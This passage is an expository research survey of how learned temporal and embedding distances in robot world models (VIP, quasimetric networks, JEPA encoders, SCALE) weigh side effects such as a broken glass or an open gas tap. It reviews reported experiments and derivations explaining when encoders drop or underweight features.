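The distance d(s, g) need not equal d(g, s). Mathematicians call a distance a quasimetric if it satisfies every rule of a metric except symmetry. Myers and colleagues give the example of a mountain, which is harder to climb than to slide down.

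### A gas tap, a mug and a glass

Suppose the designer's photograph shows the mug on the shelf, a closed gas tap and an unbroken glass. The numbers below are hypothetical. If the robot is certain to reach the goal after n steps, the successor distance is n times −log 0.99, or n × 0.01005. Myers and colleagues drop the constant factor in this special case and write the distance as n, which doesn't change how plans rank. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as in the photograph.

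| What differs from the photograph | Time to put it right | Successor distance | VIP's discounted step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gas tap is open | 2 steps | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| The mug is still on the table | 40 steps | 0.40 | 33.1 |
| The glass is broken | never | infinite | 100 |

The open tap may well be the most dangerous of these, yet it has by far the smallest distance. Suppose one plan ends with the mug on the shelf and the gas on, and another ends with the gas off and the mug three steps from the shelf. Their distances to the goal are 0.02 and 0.03, so the planner chooses the first, which leaves the gas on. If the robot continues until the distance is exactly zero, it will eventually close the tap, but robots usually stop when time runs out or when the scene is close enough to the goal.

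A distance that estimates time to the goal weighs a change by how long it takes to undo, so it reflects harm only when a harmful change also happens to be slow to undo. It reacts as strongly as possible to both a broken glass and a torn sugar packet, even though the torn packet does little harm.

Taken literally, the definition also means that a nuisance change can make the goal unreachable. If the lamp has dimmed since the designer took the photograph and the robot can't reach the lamp, it can never restore the earlier brightness, so every scene is infinitely far from the goal. The same is true if somebody has nudged the camera. This kind of distance is usable only if the encoder already treats the two brightness levels as the same state, and estimating time doesn't by itself make the encoder do that. After the glass breaks, every plan has an infinite distance, so the exact definition can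 no longer rank the plans. A trained network gives large finite numbers instead, and their ranking depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Quick to break, impossible to mend

VIP uses the length of the difference between two embeddings, which is the same in both directions. Suppose a training video shows an arm sweeping a glass off the table, and the glass goes from whole to broken in two steps. Videos run forwards, so training only includes the pair in that order and sets their distance to about 2. The distance from the broken glass back to a goal picture with a whole one is then also about 2, even though mending the glass is impossible. Footage of accidents could therefore make a symmetric distance less sensitive to accidents, though this is an inference from the formula and not an experimental result. An encoder could instead place broken scenes far from whole ones, but the distance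 would then overestimate how long it takes to break a glass.

A directed distance needs an extra term. The version that Myers and colleagues use, the metric residual network, is roughly

d(s → g) = ‖h(s) − h(g)‖ + maxᵢ max(0, kᵢ(s) − kᵢ(g))

where h and k are two learned vectors. Suppose one of the numbers in k is 10 for a broken glass and 0 for a whole one. Going from broken to whole then costs an extra 10, while going from whole to broken costs nothing extra.

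Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, added such a term to LeWorldModel. They train the learned distance from an earlier frame to a later one in the same recording to approximate the number of steps between them. When they replaced the directed version with a symmetric one, success on Push-T fell from 69.3% to 55.3%. More surprisingly, when the planner used only the plain distance between embeddings, the same replacement lowered success from 85.3% to 57.3%. The directed term plays no part in that planning, so it must have helped by changing what the encoder learned. These are averages over three runs on 50 episodes. They are decent evidence that direction matters for training, but Push-T is a poor test of irreversibility because the disc can usually push the block back.

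### What nobody recorded

All these distances come from recordings, and a recording shows only how long a trip took on one occasion. Bai and Xiong point out that that time is an upper limit on the shortest possible time. If the person in the video pauses for twenty steps, the label for that stretch is twenty steps too long.

For collateral changes, the distance back to the original state matters more, but the training data lack examples of it. Bai and Xiong's loss fits only the cost from earlier to later frames. Their directed term could represent that mending takes longer than breaking, but no training example gives the difference, so the network's estimate of it is a guess. Contrastive training does a bit better, because a broken glass paired with a whole one from another recording can turn up as a negative, which lowers the score and raises the distance. However, the same thing happens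 to any repair that nobody filmed. If the people in the videos open gas taps but never close them, training can raise the distance from an open tap to a closed one much as it does for a broken glass and a whole one. And if no glass breaks in any video, the encoder has had no training on broken glasses, and the distance it gives for one could be almost anything.

Pairs of states from different recordings cause a related problem. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the number of steps between two states and labels every pair from different recordings with the maximum distance, even though some of those states may be a single step apart. Bai and Xiong's method also keeps such pairs at least a minimum distance apart, which they acknowledge is wrong for pairs that are close.

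The triangle inequality helps estimate distances between some states that never appear in the same recording. If one recording goes from s to w and another from w to g, a distance that obeys the inequality can't put g farther from s than the sum of the distances from s to w and from w to g. Myers and colleagues tested this in a simple two-dimensional world, where the agent had to combine four types of one-way trajectory. Their method reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with around 50% for the best earlier method. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, their one-step version reached 68.0% and 74.5% on the two datasets for the largest maze. A method that learned contrastive scores in the same way, but without the triangle inequality, reached 48.6% and 54.1%. The comparison used small networks, so the size of the gain with larger ones is uncertain.

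However, the inequality only gives an upper bound on how long a trip takes. Combining recordings therefore can't show that a trip is impossible, which the distance would need to capture to single out the broken glass.

### When the walls give the answer away

Taking negatives from other recordings causes another problem, which Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied with puzzles in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. Each recording has different walls, so if the positive comes from the same game and the negatives come from other games, an encoder can find the positive just by comparing walls. The encoder got nearly 100% of these comparisons right, but its distances had little to do with how many moves separated two positions. In a plot of the embeddings, each maze formed its own tight clump.

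They call whatever stays constant throughout a recording its context. Their remedy is to draw several pairs from each recording in a training batch, so that some of the negatives come from the same game as the positive. The walls can't help with those comparisons. In an idealised version, all negatives share the context C, and training then maximises a lower bound on

I(X; X₊ | C) = I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C)

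where X and X₊ are the two states of a positive pair and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Ordinary contrastive training maximises only the first term on the right. Subtracting the second removes what the later state reveals about the maze. The equality assumes that a single state already shows the whole context, which is true of Sokoban's walls. The practical version doesn't need that assumption, and it also helped on the Rubik's Cube, where nothing stays fixed but a single turn leaves much of the cube as it was.

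In all five puzzles, the method was among the best at finding solutions within a given search budget. Ziarko and colleagues claim in their introduction that it won on four of the five, but in discussing the results they claim a strict first place on only two. The gains over ordinary contrastive training were largest in Sokoban and in Digit Jumper, a game where the number on each square sets the length of the next jump. In every puzzle except Sokoban, the agent could solve nearly all cases without search by always moving to the neighbouring state with the smallest learned distance to the goal. Solving a Rubik's Cube this way took about 400 moves, compared with an optimum of at most 26.

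Without search, this greedy rule solved few Sokoban levels. Ziarko and colleagues suggest that the reason is probably dead ends, such as when a box is stuck in a corner. Their distance is symmetric, so it can't represent a push that takes one move to make but can never be undone. This problem doesn't arise on the Rubik's Cube, where every turn can be reversed. Symmetry may not be the whole explanation, since the greedy rule did well on Digit Jumper, where a jump often can't be reversed directly either.

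For the designer with the photograph, these negatives work much as they did for the pouring robot. They make the encoder less likely to record a steady lamp or a fixed camera, but also less likely to record a glass that stands upright throughout.

### Do rewards based on time work better?

VIP's distance relies on a goal image, and this can mislead it in a scene that looks like progress but isn't. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, dropped the goal image. Their network looks at two frames u and v from a demonstration with T frames and predicts

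(v − u) ÷ (T − 1)

which is positive when v comes later and negative when it comes earlier. The reward for a robot's step is the prediction for its last two frames. Since half the training pairs run backwards, the network also sees what losing ground looks like, without anybody having to film failures.

Liu and colleagues compared VIP and TimeRewarder on one successful and one failed attempt at each of two simulated tasks. In one failed attempt, the robot grasped a basketball but never lifted it. VIP's estimate didn't reflect this partial progress, whereas TimeRewarder's rose for the grasp and then stayed below its estimate for the successful attempt. In the other failed attempt, the robot went through the motions of opening a window without touching the handle. VIP's estimate rose anyway, because the scene looked right. The researchers chose these four attempts as representative, so the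 comparison illustrates the difference but can't show how common it is.

The training results are more solid. Across ten tasks, each with 100 demonstration videos and eight runs, TimeRewarder had the highest final success rate and learned fastest on nine of them. VIP used the same type of pretrained network and the same videos. Every method also received a signal when the task was complete, so the learned rewards only had to guide the robot to its first successes. Without the backward pairs, performance dropped sharply on the basketball task and on a task where the robot pushes an object with a stick.

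Negative rewards for backward movement don't measure damage. A step backwards lowers the reward about as much as the same step forwards raises it, so the network treats every part of the demonstration as equally easy to undo. The demonstrations also contain no broken glasses, and Liu and colleagues note that a model trained only on successes can give wrong estimates for anything that wasn't in its training data. They give another example where single frames aren't enough. If a hand looks the same when it reaches for a drawer four steps from the end and when it withdraws one step from the end, the network learns the average, 2.5 steps, for both.

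Wang and colleagues compared time with appearance more directly by changing only the reward. Their agent translates a text or video task into a goal state inside a world model and practises there. In one version, the reward is the cosine similarity between the agent's state and the goal state, which depends on the angle between the two vectors. In the other, it is the negative of the predicted number of steps to the goal. Results for some of the tasks are below, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1.

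| Task | Cosine similarity | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker stands | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Two-legged walker walks | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah runs | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Robot arm turns on a stove burner | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average over 19 tasks | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Similarity was good enough for standing, where the goal is a pose, and it did better than predicted time on the burner task. It failed when the task was to keep moving, because an agent told to run could stand still. Averaged over seven tasks, the rank correlation between the learned reward and the true reward was −0.02 for similarity and 0.54 for predicted time, so the similarity reward was almost useless for telling which attempts were better. Adding a time estimate doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues added one to GenRL, a rival method that matches the task video step by step, its average went from 0.60 to 0.59.

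### Time as a planning cost

For planners, the case for time is strongest when the goal is far away. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, looked at how the plain distance in LeWorldModel grows with the number of steps k between a frame and a later goal frame. The average squared distance splits into two parts:

E‖X − Y‖² = B(k) − 2q(k)

Here X and Y are the two embeddings, q measures how strongly they vary together, and B combines the differences between their averages with the spread of each. In two navigation tasks, B hardly changed with k, and q changed less and less as k grew, so far from the goal, another step away adds almost nothing to the distance. When two frames were far from the goal and one was a step nearer, the plain distance was smaller for the nearer frame 53.4% of the time in AntMaze and 50.3% in FourRoom, a world of four connected rooms, compared with 50% for guessing.

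Yu and Ye kept the encoder unchanged and trained a small network on top of it to give nearer future frames smaller distances than farther ones. This raised the two figures to 67.7% and 61.5%. Average planning success over four tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0%, with the largest gain in AntMaze, from 18.0% to 58.7%. On a cube-moving task they also shortened the planning horizon, so the new distance may not explain all of the improvement there. Success on that task fell to 4.0% when the planner averaged the distance over the whole plan instead of using only the distance at the end. Yu and Ye attribute this to the movements the hand must make to prepare its grasp, which are necessary but still score as far from the goal.

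Since the encoder stays frozen, the new network can't recover information about a glass that the encoder left out. Its distance is also symmetric, so it has the same difficulty with breakage as VIP.

Estimated time can be a worse guide than plain distance close to the goal. Bai and Xiong's learned cost ranked pairs of Push-T frames by time better than the plain distance did, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.79. But planning with it succeeded in 69% of episodes, compared with 86% for the plain distance on the same encoder. Nearly all the failures came after the disc had touched the block, in about 14 out of 50 episodes with the time cost and 6 with the plain distance. Bai and Xiong attribute this to the fine control of position and angle needed at that stage. This fits the gas tap example, because a slightly crooked block may be only a push or two from its place, so the error adds little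 to the estimated time even though it determines whether the attempt counts as a success. Using the time cost far from the block and the plain distance near it succeeded in 77.6% of episodes, which is still lower than using the plain distance throughout.

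## Which parts of a scene does a predictive encoder leave out?

LeWorldModel, whose frozen encoder Yu and Ye reused, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It learns by predicting the embedding of the next observation, rather than from paired camera views or step counts.

A JEPA trains two networks together. The encoder f turns the current image oₜ into an embedding. The predictor p takes that embedding, usually along with the robot's action aₜ, and estimates the embedding of the next image. The loss is

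L = E‖p(f(oₜ), aₜ) − f(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR

where E is the average over recorded steps, R is an anti-collapse term and λ is its weight. The encoder appears twice in the prediction error, because it produces both the predictor's input and its target. A model that predicts pixels has a fixed target, so if leaves flicker outside the window, its error includes the leaves. A JEPA can lower its error by leaving the leaves out of the embedding. Researchers want this, since it spares the model a lot of useless detail, but the same mechanism can remove a mug that is hard to follow.

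Without the regularisation term R, the encoder could give every image the same vector and the prediction error would be zero. LeWorldModel prevents this with SIGReg, which projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and penalises the encoder if the projected values don't follow a standard normal distribution. VICReg, an older term, penalises the encoder if the numbers in the embedding vary too little across the batch or are correlated with each other. Both terms control how the embeddings spread out, but not which differences between scenes produce the spread.

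Suppose every training recording has its own lamp setting, which stays fixed throughout the recording. An encoder could measure the brightness, work out what share of recordings are darker, and return the point on the bell curve with that share below it. A recording brighter than 84% of the others would get a value of about 1. The values would follow the bell curve, as SIGReg requires, and would stay the same throughout each recording, so the predictor would only have to copy its input. Such an encoder would satisfy both parts of the loss without encoding the mug.

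### One dot, then three

Sobal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* that trained JEPAs can fail in much this way. They used a million short sequences of a blurred dot moving around a small square, with the dot's displacement as the action. They placed either random pixel noise or a photograph behind the dot. In some sequences the background changed at every frame, while in others it stayed fixed for all 17 frames and differed only between sequences.

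When the background changed, a linear probe could read the dot's position from the JEPA embeddings at least as well as from those of a model trained to reconstruct pixels. The JEPAs failed this test when the background was fixed, even after the researchers tried 100 random training settings for each type and level of noise. The reconstruction model kept working until the background was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Sobal and colleagues concluded that JEPAs tend to encode slow features, which change little or not at all during an episode.

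They then drew three dots, each in its own colour channel. The action controlled one dot, unknown actions moved another at random, and the third stayed still within each sequence but changed position between sequences. A good encoder would capture the controlled and stationary dots and ignore the random one. The table gives the probe's error in a square with sides of length 1.

| Training | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
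|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Training on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

SimCLR here means an InfoNCE loss that pairs each predicted embedding with the actual one. Inverse dynamics trains the encoder so that a further layer can predict the action taken between two consecutive embeddings. The encoder trained this way kept the controlled dot and lost the stationary one, because a dot that never moves gives no information about the action.

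Sobal and colleagues say that both JEPAs captured only the stationary dot. This is clear for VICReg, because the probe located the controlled dot less accurately than with an untrained encoder. It is less clear for SimCLR. The probe reads embeddings predicted from the first frame, so even the network trained on the true positions cannot reliably predict the random dot's later positions. That network has an error of 0.180, and SimCLR's is close, at 0.193. SimCLR's embedding probably encoded the moving dots' rough starting positions, but not how the actions then moved the controlled dot.

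Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, reproduced this finding and found the same failure in real video of a swinging pendulum with added noise. Without the noise, the embeddings formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. When the noise stayed fixed within each recording, the ring broke up into clusters of frames from the same recording. Taking the negatives from the same recording restored the ring, much as it removed the influence of the Sokoban walls. LeWorldModel uses no negatives, so this remedy doesn't directly apply to it.

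Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel itself on simple video games in *MotionJEPA*. In Pong, the agent controls two bats, a ball flies between them and a scoreboard changes slowly. Karmann and colleagues used large nonlinear probes and scaled the errors so that always guessing the average would give an error of 1. The error was 0.003 for the scoreboard, 1.002 for the bats and 0.999 for the ball. With an untrained encoder, it was between 0.09 and 0.15 for all three, so training had removed the bats and the ball from the embedding. The embedding had 192 dimensions, which was enough to represent the game's six quantities.

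Better training settings removed most of the error in Pong, lowering it to 0.018 for the bats and 0.163 for the ball. They helped less in a game where a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus. The best settings still gave an error of 0.751 for the dinosaur and 0.990 for the cactus, while the sky and the remaining lives were easy to read. The cactus is the object in these games most like a glass beside the arm's path, because the dinosaur has to avoid hitting it.

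### What the loss permits

It is odd that training removes a bat, because the predictor receives the action and could use it to predict where the bat goes next. An appendix to *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) partly explains this by dividing what a camera records into background, foreground and distractors. The background, such as the room or the camera position, stays constant within a recording but varies between recordings. The foreground is what the agent controls and is at least partly predictable from the actions. Distractors, such as other people or their shadows, move unpredictably whatever the agent does. A clock or a fan counts as background in practice, because its movement is predictable and nothing in the loss distinguishes it from the background.

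Zhang and colleagues call an encoder slow-feature collapsed if its embedding depends only on the background. They prove that if the background varies continuously between recordings, no term that depends only on the overall distribution of embeddings can rule out this collapse. They generalize the lamp example by showing that a single continuous quantity can be mapped to embeddings with any number of dimensions so that the embeddings match any target distribution. The result applies to both SIGReg and VICReg.

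They also prove a lower bound on the prediction error:

smallest possible error ≥ average variance of f(oₜ₊₁), given the full state of the scene and aₜ

Encoding a distractor always adds prediction error, because its next position is uncertain even when everything about the present is known. Encoding the background adds none. The error can reach zero exactly when the current embedding and the action together determine the next embedding. This is true of a collapsed encoder, but also of one that encodes an arm whose movement follows exactly from its position and the action. Since both can reach zero error, the loss does not favor collapse, and the training process determines which encoder is learned.

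Zhang and colleagues say that VICReg's errors on the three dots follow the order their theorem predicts. This is only partly right, because the theorem explains why slow content survives but not why predictable moving content disappears. Encoding the stationary dot adds no prediction error, and VICReg kept it. The controlled dot's position and the action fully determine its next position, so by the same theorem encoding it should add no prediction error either, but VICReg lost it as thoroughly as the random dot.

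Training can end in a full collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. In all fifteen runs that used SIGReg alone, the predictor's output barely depended on the actions. In runs longer than 50 rounds of training, only about 1% of the variance in the embeddings came from changes within recordings. A larger SIGReg weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, so the researchers added inverse dynamics to fix it. They didn't need it for a simulated cube task with a nearly constant scene, because an unchanging background can't provide the spread that SIGReg requires.

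For the designer, this means that the lamp and the room may take up space in the embedding needed to represent the mug, and may also add to the distance directly. Zhang and colleagues note that the background's contribution cancels when the current image and the goal image come from the same recording. It doesn't cancel when the goal image is the designer's photograph from the day before. Time-contrastive training didn't determine how the encoder responds to another day's lighting, whereas predictive training on varied recordings encourages the encoder to represent it.

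Which features count as slow also depends on how far ahead the predictor predicts. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs, and in the tests of what each level encodes, each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, probes could read the robot's position at every level, but the pose of its legs was harder to read at higher levels. There was little such change in a block-pushing task and a cube-moving task. Their fastest and slowest parts move at more similar speeds, so a longer horizon separates them less clearly.

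### Can an unpredictable feature earn its place?

In the cases so far, whether the encoder kept a feature depended on how that feature itself behaved. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) is perhaps the sharpest test of this view. Its images show a pattern that moves predictably and a small corner patch that is randomly light or dark at every step. The patch determines which action earns a reward, but the JEPA is trained without rewards. A probe on its embedding identified whether the patch was light or dark 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Enlarging the embedding from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised this only to 56%. The embedding had not collapsed in general, since it still varied in many independent directions. Pendharkar concludes that predictive training discards what it can't predict, even when a controller needs it.

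*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) argues that this doesn't hold for every unpredictable feature. Its example is a traffic light that changes at random while a cyclist waits at it. Encoding the light adds prediction error because its next colour is unpredictable. But the encoder needs the light's current colour to predict whether the cyclist will ride or stop, so leaving it out causes errors about the cyclist. Nothing else in the next image depends on Pendharkar's patch, so leaving the patch out causes no such errors.

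Levy and colleagues therefore judge whole sets of features. The anti-collapse term fixes the distribution of the embeddings and with it their entropy, the total amount of information they carry. A set S is feasible if an encoder can represent it and its features together carry exactly that amount. Write Yₜ(S) for their values at time t. An ideally trained encoder then represents

S* = the feasible set S with the largest I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

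where I is mutual information, as in the Sokoban work. The encoder selects the set whose present values say most about its own future, which Levy and colleagues call the predictive closure.

The proof starts by writing mutual information as the entropy of the next embedding minus the entropy that remains once the current embedding is known. The anti-collapse term fixes the entropy of the next embedding. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve with the same variance σ in each of the embedding's k numbers, the remaining entropy is (k/2) log(2πeσ) plus a constant, so lowering the squared error raises the mutual information. Without the bell-curve assumption, training still maximises a lower bound on the mutual information. The proof also assumes that every encoder matches the target distribution exactly and that training finds the best one, so it does not show where an imperfect training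 run ends up.

Among feasible sets, the winner is also the one with the smallest value of

H(Yₜ₊₁(S) | oₜ) + I(oₜ; Yₜ₊₁(S) | Yₜ(S))

where H is entropy. The left-hand term is aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains even when the whole current image is known. The right-hand term is predictive leakage. It measures what the current image reveals about the set's next values that the set's own current values don't.

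To illustrate how the two terms interact with invented numbers, suppose the embedding has room for two yes-or-no features of one bit each, and one of them is whether the cyclist is riding. The light's current colour fully determines what the cyclist does next. A nearby shop sign flickers at random and affects nothing.

| Set | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and shop sign | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
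| Cyclist and traffic light | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Two fixed details of the street | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The light and the sign are equally unpredictable, so ranking features one at a time can't separate them. The light is worth a bit more when it is in a set with the cyclist. But the last row still scores highest, so helping to predict something else doesn't guarantee that the encoder will keep a feature. If enough details stay fixed within each recording but vary between recordings, the encoder can keep those and leave out both the light and the cyclist.

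The two views agree when features evolve independently. The information a set of features carries about the future is then the sum of the information each feature carries about its own future. If all the features take up the same space, the encoder should keep the most predictable ones. If they differ in size, the choice becomes a packing problem, but each feature still has a fixed value and a fixed size. Both views predict that the encoder drops the shop sign and keeps the steady background, and both account for Sobal's backgrounds and Pendharkar's patch.

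The set view may also help explain why 192 numbers weren't enough for Pong. Levy and colleagues point out that even the finest details of a fixed pattern add nothing to the sum, so an encoder can fill any amount of space with them. No one has tested whether LeWorldModel did this with the scoreboard.

### Lights, pairs and cycles

To test these predictions, Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs on collages of small photographs. They limited the embedding to three numbers so that it could not fully represent every photograph.

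In the traffic-light experiment, the collage holds two photographs and a small light. One photograph is replaced at every step. With probability q the light determines which one, and otherwise the choice is random. The light is random at every frame, so it is equally unpredictable at every value of q. As q rises, however, the light reveals more about which photograph will stay: 0 bits at q = 0, 0.19 bits at q = 0.5 and 1 bit at q = 1. The researchers trained three models at each of five values of q. Probes read the light more accurately as q rose, which a ranking by individual predictability can't explain. A larger weight on the anti-collapse term weakened the effect.

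The next experiment used four photographs in two pairs, A with B and C with D. At each step, each photograph was replaced by either a copy of its partner or a new photograph. In the A/B pair, copying happened 80% of the time on average. Levy and colleagues raised the chance that C was copied to D from 60% to 100%, which raised the C/D average from 75% to 95%. In all three runs, the better-represented pair changed from A/B to C/D, although nothing about A and B had changed. An encoder can apparently leave out a feature because something unrelated has become more predictable.

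They also expanded the C/D pair into a cycle of 4, 8 and finally 16 photographs. The average copying rate stayed at 93%, compared with 85% for A/B. Probes read the cycle's photographs less accurately as it grew, and at 16 they read A and B better than the cycle in all three runs. Levy and colleagues expected this, because an embedding that holds only some of the cycle's photographs loses every link to or from a missing one. The evidence here is weaker, though, because the photographs also shrank from 90 pixels across to 32 as the cycle grew, which may have made them harder to encode. With a smaller anti-collapse weight, the switch to A/B also happened in only one run out of three.

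These experiments used very small models, and they support the predicted direction of the effects. Levy and colleagues leave open how large the effects are in big JEPAs trained on natural video.

### The glass beside the arm's path

If the glass stays still during each recording but its position differs between recordings, that position is a slow feature and trivial to predict. On both views, the encoder should keep it if it has enough capacity to represent it along with the wallpaper and the camera angle. As with time-contrastive training, such recordings don't determine how the embedding responds when the glass tips over. If the glass stands in the same place in every recording, its position carries no information, so the loss does not reward the encoder for representing it.

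The encoder is more likely to represent whether the glass has tipped if the arm sometimes knocks it over during training. A fallen glass usually stays down, so its state rarely changes. If it changes in one step out of a hundred, it adds at most about 0.08 bits of uncertainty per step, compared with 1 bit for the traffic light. Judged alone, the state of the glass therefore ranks just below the wallpaper. It does better still as part of a set if the embedding also holds the arm's position, because the fall can often be predicted from the position and the action. A probe could then read the state of the glass from the embedding, though tipping the glass might still barely change the distance.

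Suppose somebody keeps moving the glass, so that its next position is unpredictable. If the glass is judged alone, the encoder should drop it. But if the recordings show people reaching around the glass, its current position helps to predict the path of the hand, as the traffic light does for the cyclist, so the set view favors keeping it.

For a robot, that reason largely disappears once the predictor receives the actions. If the action determines where the arm goes next, the glass adds nothing to the prediction. Levy and colleagues derive that supplying actions should make the encoder favour whatever the agent affects, which would include the mug and a glass that the arm can hit. They haven't tested this with real actions, and in Pong, LeWorldModel left out the bats even though it received the actions. If other people keep moving the glass, and the robot gathered its data with random movements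 that ignored it, the glass is much like Pendharkar's patch. Nothing the encoder has to predict depends on it, though the designer may care about it a great deal.

The glass's contents can also matter. When a full glass tips, water spreads across the table and may reach the mug, so an encoder that represents the table's surface can predict the surface's next state better if it also represents the glass. Representing an empty glass that falls and lies still doesn't improve this prediction.

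## Can a change be encoded and still barely affect the distance?

An encoder can keep a feature but give it so little weight that a planner acts as if the feature were missing. Hu and colleagues worked out how to calculate the weight each direction in an embedding gets.

### What one direction contributes

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which a set of embeddings varies without correlation. Let cⱼ be an embedding's coordinate along direction j, measured from the average, and λⱼ the variance of that coordinate. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared distance between two embeddings z and z′ is a simple sum:

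‖z − z′‖² = Σⱼ (cⱼ − cⱼ′)²

The metric leverage of direction j is the average of its term over pairs of unrelated scenes:

E[(cⱼ − cⱼ′)²] = E[cⱼ²] + E[cⱼ′²] − 2E[cⱼ]E[cⱼ′] = λⱼ + λⱼ − 0 = 2λⱼ

The last term is zero because both coordinates average zero. A direction's leverage is therefore twice its variance, and its share of the average squared distance is its variance divided by the total variance, whether or not the task depends on that direction.

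Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first follows the robot's hand, and the second is a tenth of the mug's position. The first number and the mug's position each have a standard deviation of 1, so the leverages are 2 and 0.02. The mug therefore accounts for about 1% of the average squared distance, even though a linear probe can recover its position exactly.

Plan A puts the mug exactly where the photograph shows it but leaves the hand 0.3 away from its place there. Plan B matches the hand exactly but leaves the mug two standard deviations out of place.

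A: 0.3² + 0² = 0.09

B: 0² + 0.2² = 0.04

The planner chooses B.

Hu and colleagues prove that this gap between reading and weighting can be as wide as one likes. In their construction, d numbers hold the task state, scaled by a factor α, and n other numbers of variance 1 vary independently of it. If everything follows a bell curve, the correlation between squared embedding distance and squared state distance is

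ρ = 1 ÷ √(1 + n ÷ (α⁴d))

In the example above, n and d are both 1 and α is 0.1, which gives a correlation of 0.01. As α shrinks, the correlation approaches zero, but the probe remains perfect.

### Five tasks and two encoders

Hu and colleagues tested whether real encoders have this problem by comparing LeWorldModel with DINO-WM, a world model that plans with the frozen features of DINOv2, a pretrained image network. For each task, they calculated the rank correlation between embedding distance and distance in task state across 1.12 million pairs of held-out frames. A value of 1 would mean that pairs farther apart in state are always farther apart in the embedding. On Push-T, the state is the disc's position and the block's position and angle. The right-hand columns give the average share of variation in the state that a linear probe explained.

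| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, DINO-WM | Probe, LeWorldModel | Probe, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Push-T, the probe predicted the state slightly better from LeWorldModel's embeddings than from DINO-WM's, but LeWorldModel's distances tracked the state far less closely. Missing information explains part of the Cube result, because the probe could hardly predict the gripper's rotation from LeWorldModel's embeddings. But the correlation was zero even though the probe predicted the cube's position almost perfectly.

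LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term, SIGReg, pushes all directions towards the same variance, but the state can still have little effect on the distance if it occupies only a few of them. Suppose that six of LeWorldModel's 192 directions hold the six numbers of the Push-T state and the other 186 are unrelated to it. With α at 1, so that all directions have the same variance, the formula gives a correlation of 0.18. The measured rank correlation is not far below that, at 0.13.

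### Readable state and weighted state

Hu and colleagues then changed the training to give the state more weight. Their method, SCALE, draws 4,096 pairs of frames at each training step, half from within the same short clip and half from different recordings. It adds a penalty to LeWorldModel's loss:

penalty = 1 − correlation(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖², ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖²)

where z is a frame's embedding and q its task state. Training needs the true state from the simulator, but planning needs only images.

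SCALE might also make the state easier to read from the embedding, which could improve planning by itself. The researchers therefore used the same state information to train a control version, in which a small extra network predicts the state from the embedding and training penalises its errors. Like a probe, this network can amplify a weak signal, so training can succeed without giving the state more weight in the distance.

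The next table compares the two methods. The success rates are averages over five search budgets and two training runs. The planner is iCEM, a refined version of the cross-entropy method.

| Task | Correlation, SCALE | Correlation, control | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, SCALE | Success, control | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.77 | 0.18 | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 51.7% |
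| Reacher | 0.53 | 0.17 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.56 | 0.03 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.77 | 0.41 | 82.5% | 92.7% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.80 | 0.52 | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 90.4% |

The control shows that making the state easier to read from an embedding doesn't necessarily give it much more weight in the distance. On Push-T, the probe explained 98% of the variation in state for the control, up from 92% for LeWorldModel, but the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.18. SCALE raised the correlation and improved planning on every task. The planning gains were 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with iCEM and 0.3 to 11.7 with the ordinary cross-entropy method.

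The correlation is less closely linked to planning success. On Push-T, the control planned slightly better than SCALE despite a much lower correlation. DINO-WM's correlation was nearly as high as SCALE's, but its success rate was the lowest of the four. Part of the reason is that its error in predicting where a plan ends was about eight times LeWorldModel's, relative to typical distances in each embedding. On PointMaze, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM had almost the same correlation, but their success rates differed by 9.5 points.

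A larger penalty weight isn't always better. In a single training run on PointMaze, the success rate was 80.2% without the penalty, 91.7% with a small weight, 83.4% with the weight used in the main experiments and 75.2% with ten times that weight.

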